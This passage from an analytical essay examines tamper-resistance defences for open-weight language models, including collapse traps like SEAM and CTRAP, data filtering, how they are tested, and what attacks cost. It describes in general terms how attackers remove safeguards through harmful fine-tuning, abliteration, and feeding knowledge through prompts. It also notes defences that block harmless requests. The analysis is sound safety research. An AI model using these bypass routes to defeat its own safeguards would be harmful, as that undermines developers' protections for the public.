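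Nobody seems to have published tests of how any of these affects a model defended with SEAM or CTRAP. Quantisation looks the least risky, since there is no particular reason for rounding errors to point in the harmful direction. They might still damage the defended model if it is unusually sensitive to small changes.

The effect on merging is harder to predict. Someone might merge a protected model with another user's version without knowing how that user trained it. If that version had gone through harmful fine-tuning, averaging the weights would move the protected model part of the way in the same direction, even though the person merging them might never have seen a harmful example.

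Long benign training moves the model far from the released weights. This might make the trap fade, leaving the customer with a working but unprotected model, or it might eventually start to damage the model. The existing tests are too small to show whether either happens. CTRAP's benign tests, for example, used 500 examples per task, with 20 passes through each set.

### Who decides what counts as harmful?

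The developer decides what counts as harmful before release, by choosing the harmful examples. SEAM and CTRAP both use examples from BeaverTails or data derived from it, so the people who built and labelled that dataset made much of that decision.

Some of the resulting judgements are debatable. Yi and colleagues illustrate CTRAP with a question about the worst curse words in the United States. A classifier labels the other models' answers as hate speech and offensive language, while the CTRAP model repeats "error". A moderation team or a dictionary editor might need such a list.

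The developer doesn't fully control which subjects the defence covers either. A SEAM model trained on seven categories of harm also reacted to seven others, which is useful against attackers but means the defence can cover subjects nobody chose to block. TAR's trouble with basic biology is a clearer case, since its designers had tried to preserve harmless knowledge.

Ordinary refusals also impose the developer's judgement, but a user can see a refusal and then rephrase the request or fine-tune the model to be less cautious. If the model contains a trap, that fine-tuning can damage it. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the categories they used and testing the model with people who work in sensitive fields, though detailed examples of what sets off the trap would also help attackers.

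### After an unexplained collapse

An honest user whose model starts producing nonsense may not suspect a defence, because faulty data, a programming mistake or overly aggressive training can have the same effect. A model that collapses under CTRAP repeats the word "error", which is a recognisable sign, but under SEAM it produces strings of small words that look like the result of an ordinary failed training run.

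The best first step is to go back to the original download and check that it still works. Repairing the collapsed copy is unlikely to be worthwhile, because further training did little to improve a collapsed SEAM model. If an unprotected version of the same model exists, the user can train it on the same data. If that version also breaks, the problem is probably in the data or the training method. If only the protected version breaks, the defence is the likelier cause, and the user can report this to the developer or switch models.

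Partial damage is more dangerous than total collapse because it is easier to miss. A SEAM model can still write fluently after harmful training has lowered its general ability. If legitimate training had a similar effect, a medical tool might make more mistakes while sounding just as confident. Anyone who fine-tunes a protected model should therefore compare it with the original before deploying it, both on general abilities and on the task they trained it for.

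## Can anyone verify that a model will collapse when misused?

Honest users can look for damage by comparing a protected model with the original. Checking the protection itself is harder, because it is supposed to work against every attack that somebody might try after the release. Tests so far can show that it fails but not that it always works, and the existing proofs are about other claims.

### The claim to check

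Put precisely, the promise is that every attack within a stated budget leaves a model that is either harmless or useless:

$$\text{for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_B: \quad H(a(\theta)) \le h \quad \text{or} \quad U(a(\theta)) \le u$$

- 𝓐_B is the collection of attacks that someone with budget B could carry out.
- a(θ) stands for the weights that attack a produces from the released weights θ.
- H is a measure of harmfulness and h the highest acceptable value.
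- U is a measure of general ability, and a model at or below u counts as useless.

Wang and colleagues' criterion for a compromised model corresponds to h = 10% and u = 30%.

A single attack that exceeds both limits refutes the claim, but confirming it would mean trying every attack in the collection. An attacker chooses the data, the training method, its intensity and length, and which weights to change. Even ten options for each of six such choices give a million combinations. Testing only a sample assumes that similar attacks give similar results, but small changes turned failed attacks on RepNoise and TAR into successful ones.

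Sampling also gives weaker evidence than it seems to. Suppose testers run an attack 20 times with different random seeds and it always fails. If the true chance of success is p, the chance of seeing 20 failures is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

This is still 5% when p is about 14%, so 20 failures can't rule out an attack that works one time in eight. In the earlier example, where each run cost $20, the success rate had to be 1 in 50,000 for a success to cost $1 million. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is that low would take about 150,000 failed runs and cost $3 million. Even then, the result would hold only for attacks chosen the same way as the sample, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

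SEAM starts from an ordinary chatbot and trains it for 500 steps, so reversing those changes and then fine-tuning the chatbot for harm would produce a version that is both harmful and useful. A claim that the model will collapse when misused therefore has to mean that attackers can't find such a version within their budget, which is much harder to prove than that none exists.

### What the proofs cover

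SEAM comes with a theorem, but it concerns the construction of the trap. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on the error of their finite-difference estimate of the self-destructive loss's gradient, where ε is the small distance that the weights move:

$$\big\|\widehat{\nabla L_{\text{sd}}} - \nabla L_{\text{sd}}\big\| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left(\frac{\Lambda_h}{\|g_h\|} + \frac{\Lambda_b}{\|g_b\|}\right) + O(\epsilon^2)$$

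- The left side is the distance between the estimated gradient and the exact one.
- Λ_h and Λ_b measure how quickly the curvatures of the harmful and benign losses change near the current weights.
- ‖g_h‖ and ‖g_b‖ are the lengths of the two gradients.
- O(ε²) is a remainder that shrinks with the square of ε.

Halving ε roughly halves the limit. A small gradient loosens the limit, and a well-trained model may have a small gradient on benign data. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth and that their curvature doesn't change too abruptly nearby.

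According to the formula, each training step pushes the gradients apart roughly as intended. The formula has no term for an attack, the number of steps an attacker takes or the ability the model retains afterwards. The theorem applies equally to the SEAM version of Llama3-8b, even though that model met the criterion for a compromised model after one attack.

Proofs for other designs have similar gaps. TokenBuncher's theorem limits how strongly reinforcement learning can change the model only where the model's answers have low entropy, and SpecDef's guarantee concerns curvature, which an informed attacker can reduce. A proof of collapse would have to show that every feasible attack makes the model's abilities fail before it makes the model harmful, and no published proof for a language model does this.

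### A rating with limits

Qi and colleagues, who compared safeguards with rated safes, suggest that developers should limit their claims to particular kinds of attack.

These ratings are narrow. Under the standard from UL (2009), an American safety-testing company, a TL-15 rating covers only the door and front face of a safe. Other classes cover the whole body, or attacks with cutting torches or explosives. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, testers have 15 minutes and may use picks, carbide drills, sledgehammers and ordinary hand tools, but not power saws or abrasive cutting wheels. They also have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart before the test begins.

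A rating for a model would need equivalents of all these limits.

| Part of the rating | TL-15 safe | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Door and front face | One exact set of weights |
| Allowed tools | Picks, drills, sledgehammers, hand tools | Named classes of attack, such as full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Excluded tools | Power saws, cutting wheels | Named exclusions, such as abliteration or merging |
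| Limit | 15 minutes | Computing, number of runs and amount of harmful data |
| Testers' knowledge | Blueprints and a safe to dismantle | The defence's method, code and training data |
| Failure | An opening through the door or front face | Any saved version above set levels of harmfulness and ability |

The limit on the number of runs matters as much as the limit on computing per run. The rating should report the worst result rather than the average. It should also expire, because computing gets cheaper and people invent new attacks.

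A fifteen-minute rating is useful to a shop whose alarm brings the police in ten, but nobody interrupts an attack on a private copy of a model, so a delay helps only if it makes the attacker give up. A model rating would therefore state how much an attacker could spend on known methods without succeeding, rather than how long the model could resist.

### Telling a harmful answer from a broken one

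A rating like this depends on measuring harmfulness in models that may be writing nonsense. SEAM's harmfulness score is the average of a classifier's ratings of individual answers, not the share of answers that are harmful. If the classifier gave each piece of gibberish a 50% probability of being harmful, the score would be 50% even though no answer helped anyone. This may explain why the collapsed Qwen2.5-3b scored 52.5%. Llama3-8b is a milder case. After the second-strongest attack, its harmfulness score was 16.0%, even though its zero-shot score was 26.6%, close to guessing.

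A language model can act as a second judge. On the attacked but undefended Llama-2-7b, GPT-4o's scores were within 6.5 percentage points of the classifier's, so the choice of judge seems to matter little when the answers are fluent. The check didn't include the collapsed Qwen model, where a second opinion would have been most useful. A judge can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a garbled answer that contains a usable fact.

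Evaluators therefore need to measure harmfulness and ability on the same attacked model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP questions by the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is the rise in this number when someone removes the model's safeguards.

They tested Llama-3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. The safety gap therefore grew with size. A developer who tested only the original models would have missed the growing danger, because most of them scored below 0.05 whatever their size.

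Multiplying the WMDP score by the compliance rate works less well for a collapsed model. A model that guesses scores 25% on WMDP. If a judge mistakes half of its gibberish for compliance, its effective dangerous capability is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, more than twice the level of most of the intact chatbots. Subtracting the score expected from guessing before multiplying would fix this. Dombrowski and colleagues didn't test any tamper-resistant models, so they didn't face this problem.

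They also had a language model grade answers to 100 harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuning away the safeguards typically lowered these grades by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, even though it had barely changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A test of collapse should therefore include written answers.

Even with good measurements, someone has to decide what counts as useless. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for Llama-2-7b at a zero-shot score of 30%. Hossain and colleagues allow at most a 10% relative loss, which would put the threshold at about 46% on the same score. An attack that produces a harmful model scoring 40% would therefore succeed by Wang and colleagues' standard but fail by Hossain and colleagues'. An attacker who wants help with one harmful task may not care about either threshold, because they can accept a model that can no longer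 do mathematics. The most relevant ability is the one that task needs, which general benchmarks measure only indirectly.

### Following the whole attack

Most evaluations measure a model only before and after an attack. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) also measure it during the attack. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps resists better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

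At each measurement they multiply safety by capability to get a tamper resistance score. Adding these scores up over an attack of T steps gives the tamper resistance integral, or TRI:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t)\, dt$$

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they appear to be averages over the attack rather than totals.

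Multiplying safety by capability at each step gives a different result from multiplying their averages. Suppose a model is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of an attack, then fully capable but completely unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability are both 0.5, so their product is 0.25. The TRI is 0, because the model was never safe and capable at the same time.

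Dahlgren and Muhamed ran four fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps on eleven models and tested each model every 100 steps.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, no added defence | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, no added defence | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

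Both latent adversarial training and representation rerouting work on a model's internal representations. The best defended model beat the undefended Llama by only 0.005 on the TRI. Changing one training setting moved the undefended Llama's score by 0.022, so that lead means little. The top two models had no tamper defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully chosen synthetic training data may explain its result, which would mean that the TRI partly reflects a model's initial knowledge.

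TAR came last because its capability averaged 0.144. Its high average safety score of 0.917 implies that it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Most likely, the model often failed to give a valid answer, and the scoring program counted these failures as safety.

The TRI is a poor measure for self-destructing models because it counts collapse as a failure. A model that has collapsed to guessing on four-option questions has a safety of 0.75 and a capability of 0.25, which multiply to a score of about 0.19. A harmful and capable model that gets 70% of the biology questions and 65% of the general ones right scores 0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.20. The TRI therefore gives nearly the same score to the outcome a trap is meant to produce and the one it is meant to prevent.

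Safety and capability should still be measured throughout the attack, particularly when testing for collapse. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that they didn't decline steadily and sometimes recovered for a while. Since an attacker can keep the best saved version, testers should look for the model's most dangerous moment rather than an average. Checking every 100 steps could miss a short period when the model was harmful but hadn't yet collapsed.

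### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested it on the assumption that an attacker would have machine-learning expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but would lack the means to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used the company's own reinforcement-learning system to remove gpt-oss-120b's refusals and raise its ability in biology and cybersecurity as far as they could.

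The researchers easily removed the model's refusals, cutting the refusal rate for unsafe prompts to nearly zero while preserving its general capabilities. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. The resulting model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it was about level with o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, the open-weight model in the comparison.

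Cybersecurity training helped little. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 throughout, and no model completed the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's model card, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss didn't reach that level either. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

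The researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated the worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and an attacker could try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. They also did not fine-tune the rival open models for harmful uses, so the comparison probably understated what those models could do.

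### How a trap could distort the test

A collapse trap would add another way to underestimate the danger. Suppose harmful fine-tuning could raise an unprotected model's score on a test of dangerous biology to 70%. The developer installs a trap and repeats the test, and every fine-tuning run collapses, with a best score of 30%. A risk assessment that gives 30% as the worst case is correct only if no attacker ever finds a way past the trap. Otherwise the true figure may be close to 70%.

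If testers try to make an ordinary model more dangerous and fail, that suggests the model lacks the dangerous ability. Failure is weaker evidence when the model has been trained to collapse under harmful fine-tuning, because the testers may just have chosen the wrong attack. A badly configured training run can also break a model that has no such trap. The better the defence looks in testing, the less testers learn about whether the model still has the dangerous ability.

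The developer can avoid this by testing the model both before and after installing the trap. Fine-tuning the unprotected version estimates the danger if the defence fails, and attacking the protected version estimates how much the defence adds. The developer should report the two results separately. OpenAI ran its evaluations on a near-final version of gpt-oss, which was reasonable for a model without a trap, but a trap installed after such tests could make the released model respond very differently to the same training.

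Some traps would not have affected OpenAI's test, which relied mainly on reinforcement learning. SEAM did little to stop this kind of training in Feng and colleagues' experiments. TokenBuncher targets reinforcement learning, so it would be more likely to distort OpenAI's result.

### What an outside auditor would need

At OpenAI's request, METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's method under a nondisclosure agreement. It received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts from tests of a different model, o4-mini, after harmful fine-tuning. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days.

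METR made 17 recommendations. By its count, OpenAI implemented eight and partly addressed a ninth, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biological and chemical risk, but it didn't share them or its reasoning. OpenAI also reviewed METR's account before publication and had one reference to the unpublished draft removed.

The review improved the study. It led OpenAI to add training data closer to one of the most important biology tests, for example. But METR was commenting on an attack that OpenAI carried out, and an auditor of a collapse claim would have to carry out its own. That requires:

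- **Two sets of weights.** The auditor needs the protected model and the same model without the trap, to separate the trap's effect from ordinary damage.
- **The full method.** Qi and colleagues found a way past TAR by studying why some attacks on it failed. An auditor without the code and training data would have to rediscover what a determined attacker might work out or obtain.
- **A budget that matches the claim.** A thousand runs at $20 each cost $20,000, which an independent group could afford. If the claim covers an attacker with $1 million, a serious audit could cost about as much.
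- **Criteria fixed beforehand.** The auditor and developer should agree on the measures of harmfulness and ability, and on what counts as failure, before anyone sees a result.
- **Freedom to publish a failure.** One successful attack is enough to refute the claim, so a developer that can suppress it can make any defence look sound. The auditor can report the class of attack and the outcome without publishing a recipe.

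### Whether secrecy would help

Disclosing this much would help attackers defeat some designs, such as Self-Destruct, because an informed user can undo the trap.

SEAM relies less on secrecy. Wang and colleagues published their code, and they also tried attacking the self-destructive loss itself, which takes detailed knowledge of the method. The attack failed. An informed attack is the right kind of test, but this was a single attack by the defence's own designers.

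The trap would also be hard to keep secret. Anyone with the weights could calculate the harmful and benign gradients and check whether they point in opposite directions, and the first unexplained collapse would give attackers a reason to look. Encryption systems are designed on the assumption that opponents know everything except the key, but an open-weight model has no key to hide because the attacker already has the whole file. A trap that works only while nobody understands it could stop protecting the model once one person works it out.

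Developers can still withhold some details. When OpenAI published its study, it described its harmful fine-tuning only in general terms and kept the resulting weights private. A developer could likewise publish how a trap works and which attacks it withstood, while giving the harmful training examples and the successful attacks only to auditors. Honest users would then be aware of the trap, which they need to know about if their own fine-tuning goes wrong.

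## What would such a defence add to an open-weight release?

A developer who wants to stop an open-weight model from helping with biological weapons can leave the dangerous material out of its training text, which is simpler than building a collapse trap. In tests, this filtering has worked better than most defences added after training, though it has gaps. How much either defence adds to a release also depends on the cost of an attack and on which other models an attacker can download.

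### Never teaching the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on filtered versions of it, then compared the models' knowledge of biological threats.

Their filter had two stages. The first used a list of key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on threat-related biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. The second stage used a small classifier to remove any remaining documents that appeared threat-related. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

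The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word list flagged, about 8.4% of the main training text. Much of the dropped text was harmless biology, yet the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. On threat-related questions where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text, for up to 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid those other defences but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, so users are unlikely to undo filtering by accident.

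Outside testing has been less favourable. In the comparison of ten defences described earlier, a filtered model from the same project regained the tested knowledge after 126 steps at the strongest setting. The two teams measured recovery differently, so their step counts aren't directly comparable. But O'Brien and colleagues themselves warn that the worst attack could achieve more than theirs did.

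### Where filtering stops working

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 threat-related questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. When they supplied the abstract along with the question, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. The researchers point out that anyone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply for a single fact, but a weaker one for a novice who needs the paper explained.

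Filtering also seems to work only for specialised knowledge. When other researchers removed toxic or generally harmful text from training data, the resulting models were not consistently harder to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance can emerge from almost any text.

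The results are mixed even within science. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether filtering protects biological models against determined people who fine-tune them. In their 2026 review of open problems, Casper and colleagues say that one version of filtering proved ineffective for gpt-oss, and they question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since both draw on much the same knowledge.

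Capability collapse might help fill these gaps. A developer can't filter out a model's ability to write threatening letters without also filtering out its ability to write letters, but SEAM and CTRAP try to make the model lose its general capabilities if someone fine-tunes it to use that ability for harm.

### Could a developer use both?

In theory, self-destruction and training-data filtering cover some of each other's weaknesses. SEAM gave almost no protection against abliteration, which removes a model's refusals without training it on harmful data. If the developer had also filtered dangerous material out of the training text, the abliterated model would comply with harmful requests but have little dangerous knowledge. The attacker would then have to train it on that material, which might trigger the collapse.

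The published work on Deep Ignorance, SEAM and CTRAP does not test this combination. In the nearest experiment, O'Brien and colleagues paired filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the supplied abstracts, and the pairing resisted a wider range of attacks than either defence alone. But no model withstood an attacker who fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract.

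That attack includes harmful training, which a collapse trap is designed to react to, so a trap might help where circuit breaking failed. But SEAM builds its trap from harmful questions and answers, while someone restoring missing biology would train on scientific papers, which may push the weights in a different direction. A developer could build the trap from such papers instead, but then a biologist who fine-tuned the model on related research might set it off. An attacker could also avoid the trap by removing the refusals without training and pasting the relevant documents into the prompt, which would supply the knowledge the model lacks.

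Adding a second defence doesn't always help. O'Brien and colleagues also tried mixing false information about biological threats into the training text. This didn't convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on threat-related questions.

### What an attack costs

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which costs about $200 at a rental price of $6 per processor-hour. The filtered models withstood this attack, so breaking them this way would cost at least $200. If each of the 126 steps in the outside test cost about as much, that attack needed less than $3 of computing.

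O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 training steps can run thousands more for little extra money. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting suitable attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data is a serious obstacle. It isn't one for an attacker who only wants to remove refusals, since Qi and colleagues did this with ten examples. If the first attacker shares the data or the finished model, later attackers also avoid the expense.

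No safeguard can make an attack cost more than training an equivalent model from scratch. The Deep Ignorance models were trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used. At the same price per token, training a new one would cost around $360,000.

This ceiling falls over time. Suppose that each year computing gets 1.4 times cheaper and better methods cut the computing needed to a third. After three years, the $360,000 model would cost about $4,900. Cheaper computing alone would lower the cost only to about $131,000. Most of the fall therefore comes from the assumption about better methods, which is the less certain of the two.

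Nobody seems to have measured how the cost of undoing filtering grows with the size of the model. One simple way to describe the possibilities is

$$C(N) = \$200 \times \left(\frac{N}{7\ \text{billion}}\right)^k$$

- N is the number of weights in the model.
- C is the cost of an attack like the one above.
- k sets how quickly the cost grows. At k = 1, a model ten times as large costs ten times as much to attack.

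| Growth in cost | 7 billion weights | 70 billion | 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | $200 | about $630 | $2,000 |
| k = 1 | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| k = 2 | $200 | $20,000 | $2 million |

If the attacker needs the same amount of text whatever the model's size, k is about 1, because the compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which would push k below 1. They might also infer the missing knowledge from related subjects that the filter left in. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need more extensive filtering. For k to be 2, the attack would have to require much more data on a larger model than on a small one, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

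A collapse defence could multiply these costs, because the attacker has to start again from the original download after each ruined run. The best economic argument for using both defences is that filtering makes each attempt longer and collapse forces the attacker to make more of them.

### When another model will do

An attacker doesn't have to break the protected model at all. They will tend to take the cheapest route to a model that is good enough for their purpose:

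$$C_{\text{attacker}} = \min(C_{\text{break}},\ C_{\text{bypass}},\ C_{\text{other}},\ C_{\text{scratch}})$$

- C_break is the cost of fine-tuning the protected model despite its defence.
- C_bypass is the cost of getting harmful answers from it without fine-tuning.
- C_other is the cost of using a different model.
- C_scratch is the cost of training a new one.

A collapse defence raises only the cost of harmfully fine-tuning the model it protects. If an equally capable model without the defence is free to download, it makes no difference whether the defence costs $10,000 or $1 million to defeat.

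Such models are easy to find. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, writes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. A safeguard that only American developers adopted would not cover any of these. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, writes that new models arrive "every few weeks". Even if a developer's protected model is the best available, the defence might therefore help only until somebody releases an unprotected model that is as good.

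Protecting new models also wouldn't take old ones out of circulation. Casper and colleagues include Stable Diffusion 1.x, an early open image generator, among the models that people commonly use for deepfakes.

The usual reply is that making harmful fine-tuning harder still stops people with less skill, money or determination. Some will give up after a few ruined runs, and some won't know which other model to try. If more developers adopted working defences, there would also be fewer unprotected models comparable to the best ones. The first developer to adopt a defence might therefore achieve little alone but make the next developer's defence more worthwhile.

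However, the least skilled people don't need to fine-tune anything, because Hugging Face already holds thousands of models without safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss alone. If one capable person defeats a trap and uploads the resulting model, anyone can download and use it.

The reply is more convincing for weapons-related knowledge than for refusals. Many people who dislike refusals are happy to share a model without them. Someone who had spent months restoring knowledge of biological weapons would have good reasons to keep the model secret, so the next attacker might have to start again. The evidence for filtering is also strongest for this kind of harm, and a collapse defence would have to improve on filtering to justify its extra risk to honest users.

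### What developers have released

No major developer appears to have released a model with a collapse defence.

Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, along with those of several image and video generators. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training. Six of the ten language-model reports included some description of choosing training data for safety, though in some cases this was fine-tuning data rather than filtering of the original text. They stress that developers may use methods they don't report. They suggest three possible reasons why tamper-resistant training doesn't appear in the reports: developers don't use it, they use it without documenting it, or the methods aren't good enough yet.

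The review treats tamper resistance as one layer of protection among several, alongside data filtering, testing with simulated attacks, gradual release and tracing what happens to models afterwards. It has no separate category for collapse. For future work, it suggests running tamper-resistance training for much longer, or during the original training, and simulating more kinds of attack. It also acknowledges that training a finished model may never make some kinds of knowledge hard enough to recover.

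Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open models. Collapse defences fit this view, because most of the benefit goes to people who will never use the model. The developer pays for the extra training and loses some performance, and its honest customers risk a ruined model.

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, followed the same pattern when it released its open-weight model Inkling in 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the company's own safety tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a fine-tuning study of how dangerous a modified copy could become. OpenAI had done a similar study for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company is interested in reducing dangerous knowledge through filtering or later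 training, but calls this "an active research question rather than an established solution".

That conclusion is the substitution argument applied to the release decision. If a model is no more dangerous than what people can already download, a developer can justify releasing it without a new safeguard. This test is weak because every release can become part of the baseline for the next one. Transformer makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's comparison for gpt-oss, calling it "a moving target", and notes that developers have no shared standards for these decisions.

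### What the law asks for

The European Union comes closest to asking for tamper resistance. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Under the code, developers must also take into account how they plan to release the model, which is especially important for open weights.

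The code doesn't specify how to achieve this robustness. Its examples include filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse and delaying the release of the weights, but not tamper-resistant training or collapse. A developer could propose a collapse defence under the last item on the list, "other emerging safety mitigations". The developer would then have to test it against fine-tuning attacks and consider how likely the protection is to weaken in future. Outside evaluators should normally also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which they would need to audit a collapse defence.

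The code says developers should restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks turn out to be unacceptable, but a recall is impossible once the weights are public. The code also accepts a version of the substitution argument. Developers needn't follow the code's rules on protecting weights from theft if a more capable model is already free to download.

The code also has limited reach. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the safety chapter applies only to the few developers with the most advanced models. Its list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI but not Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show compliance another way.

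Recent proposals in the United States focus on who releases open models and what checks the models must pass first. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) suggests giving AI companies legal permission to cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. Whether a model needed tamper resistance to pass would depend on whether the evaluators fine-tuned it.

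Other writers consider controls outside the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can help, but only at certain chokepoints. Sophie, in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, describes four kinds of action the US government could take if it judged the biological risk from open models unacceptable. She would prefer safeguards to become robust enough to make such action unnecessary.

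These are proposals from think tanks and commentators rather than bills, so they don't settle what Congress might require.
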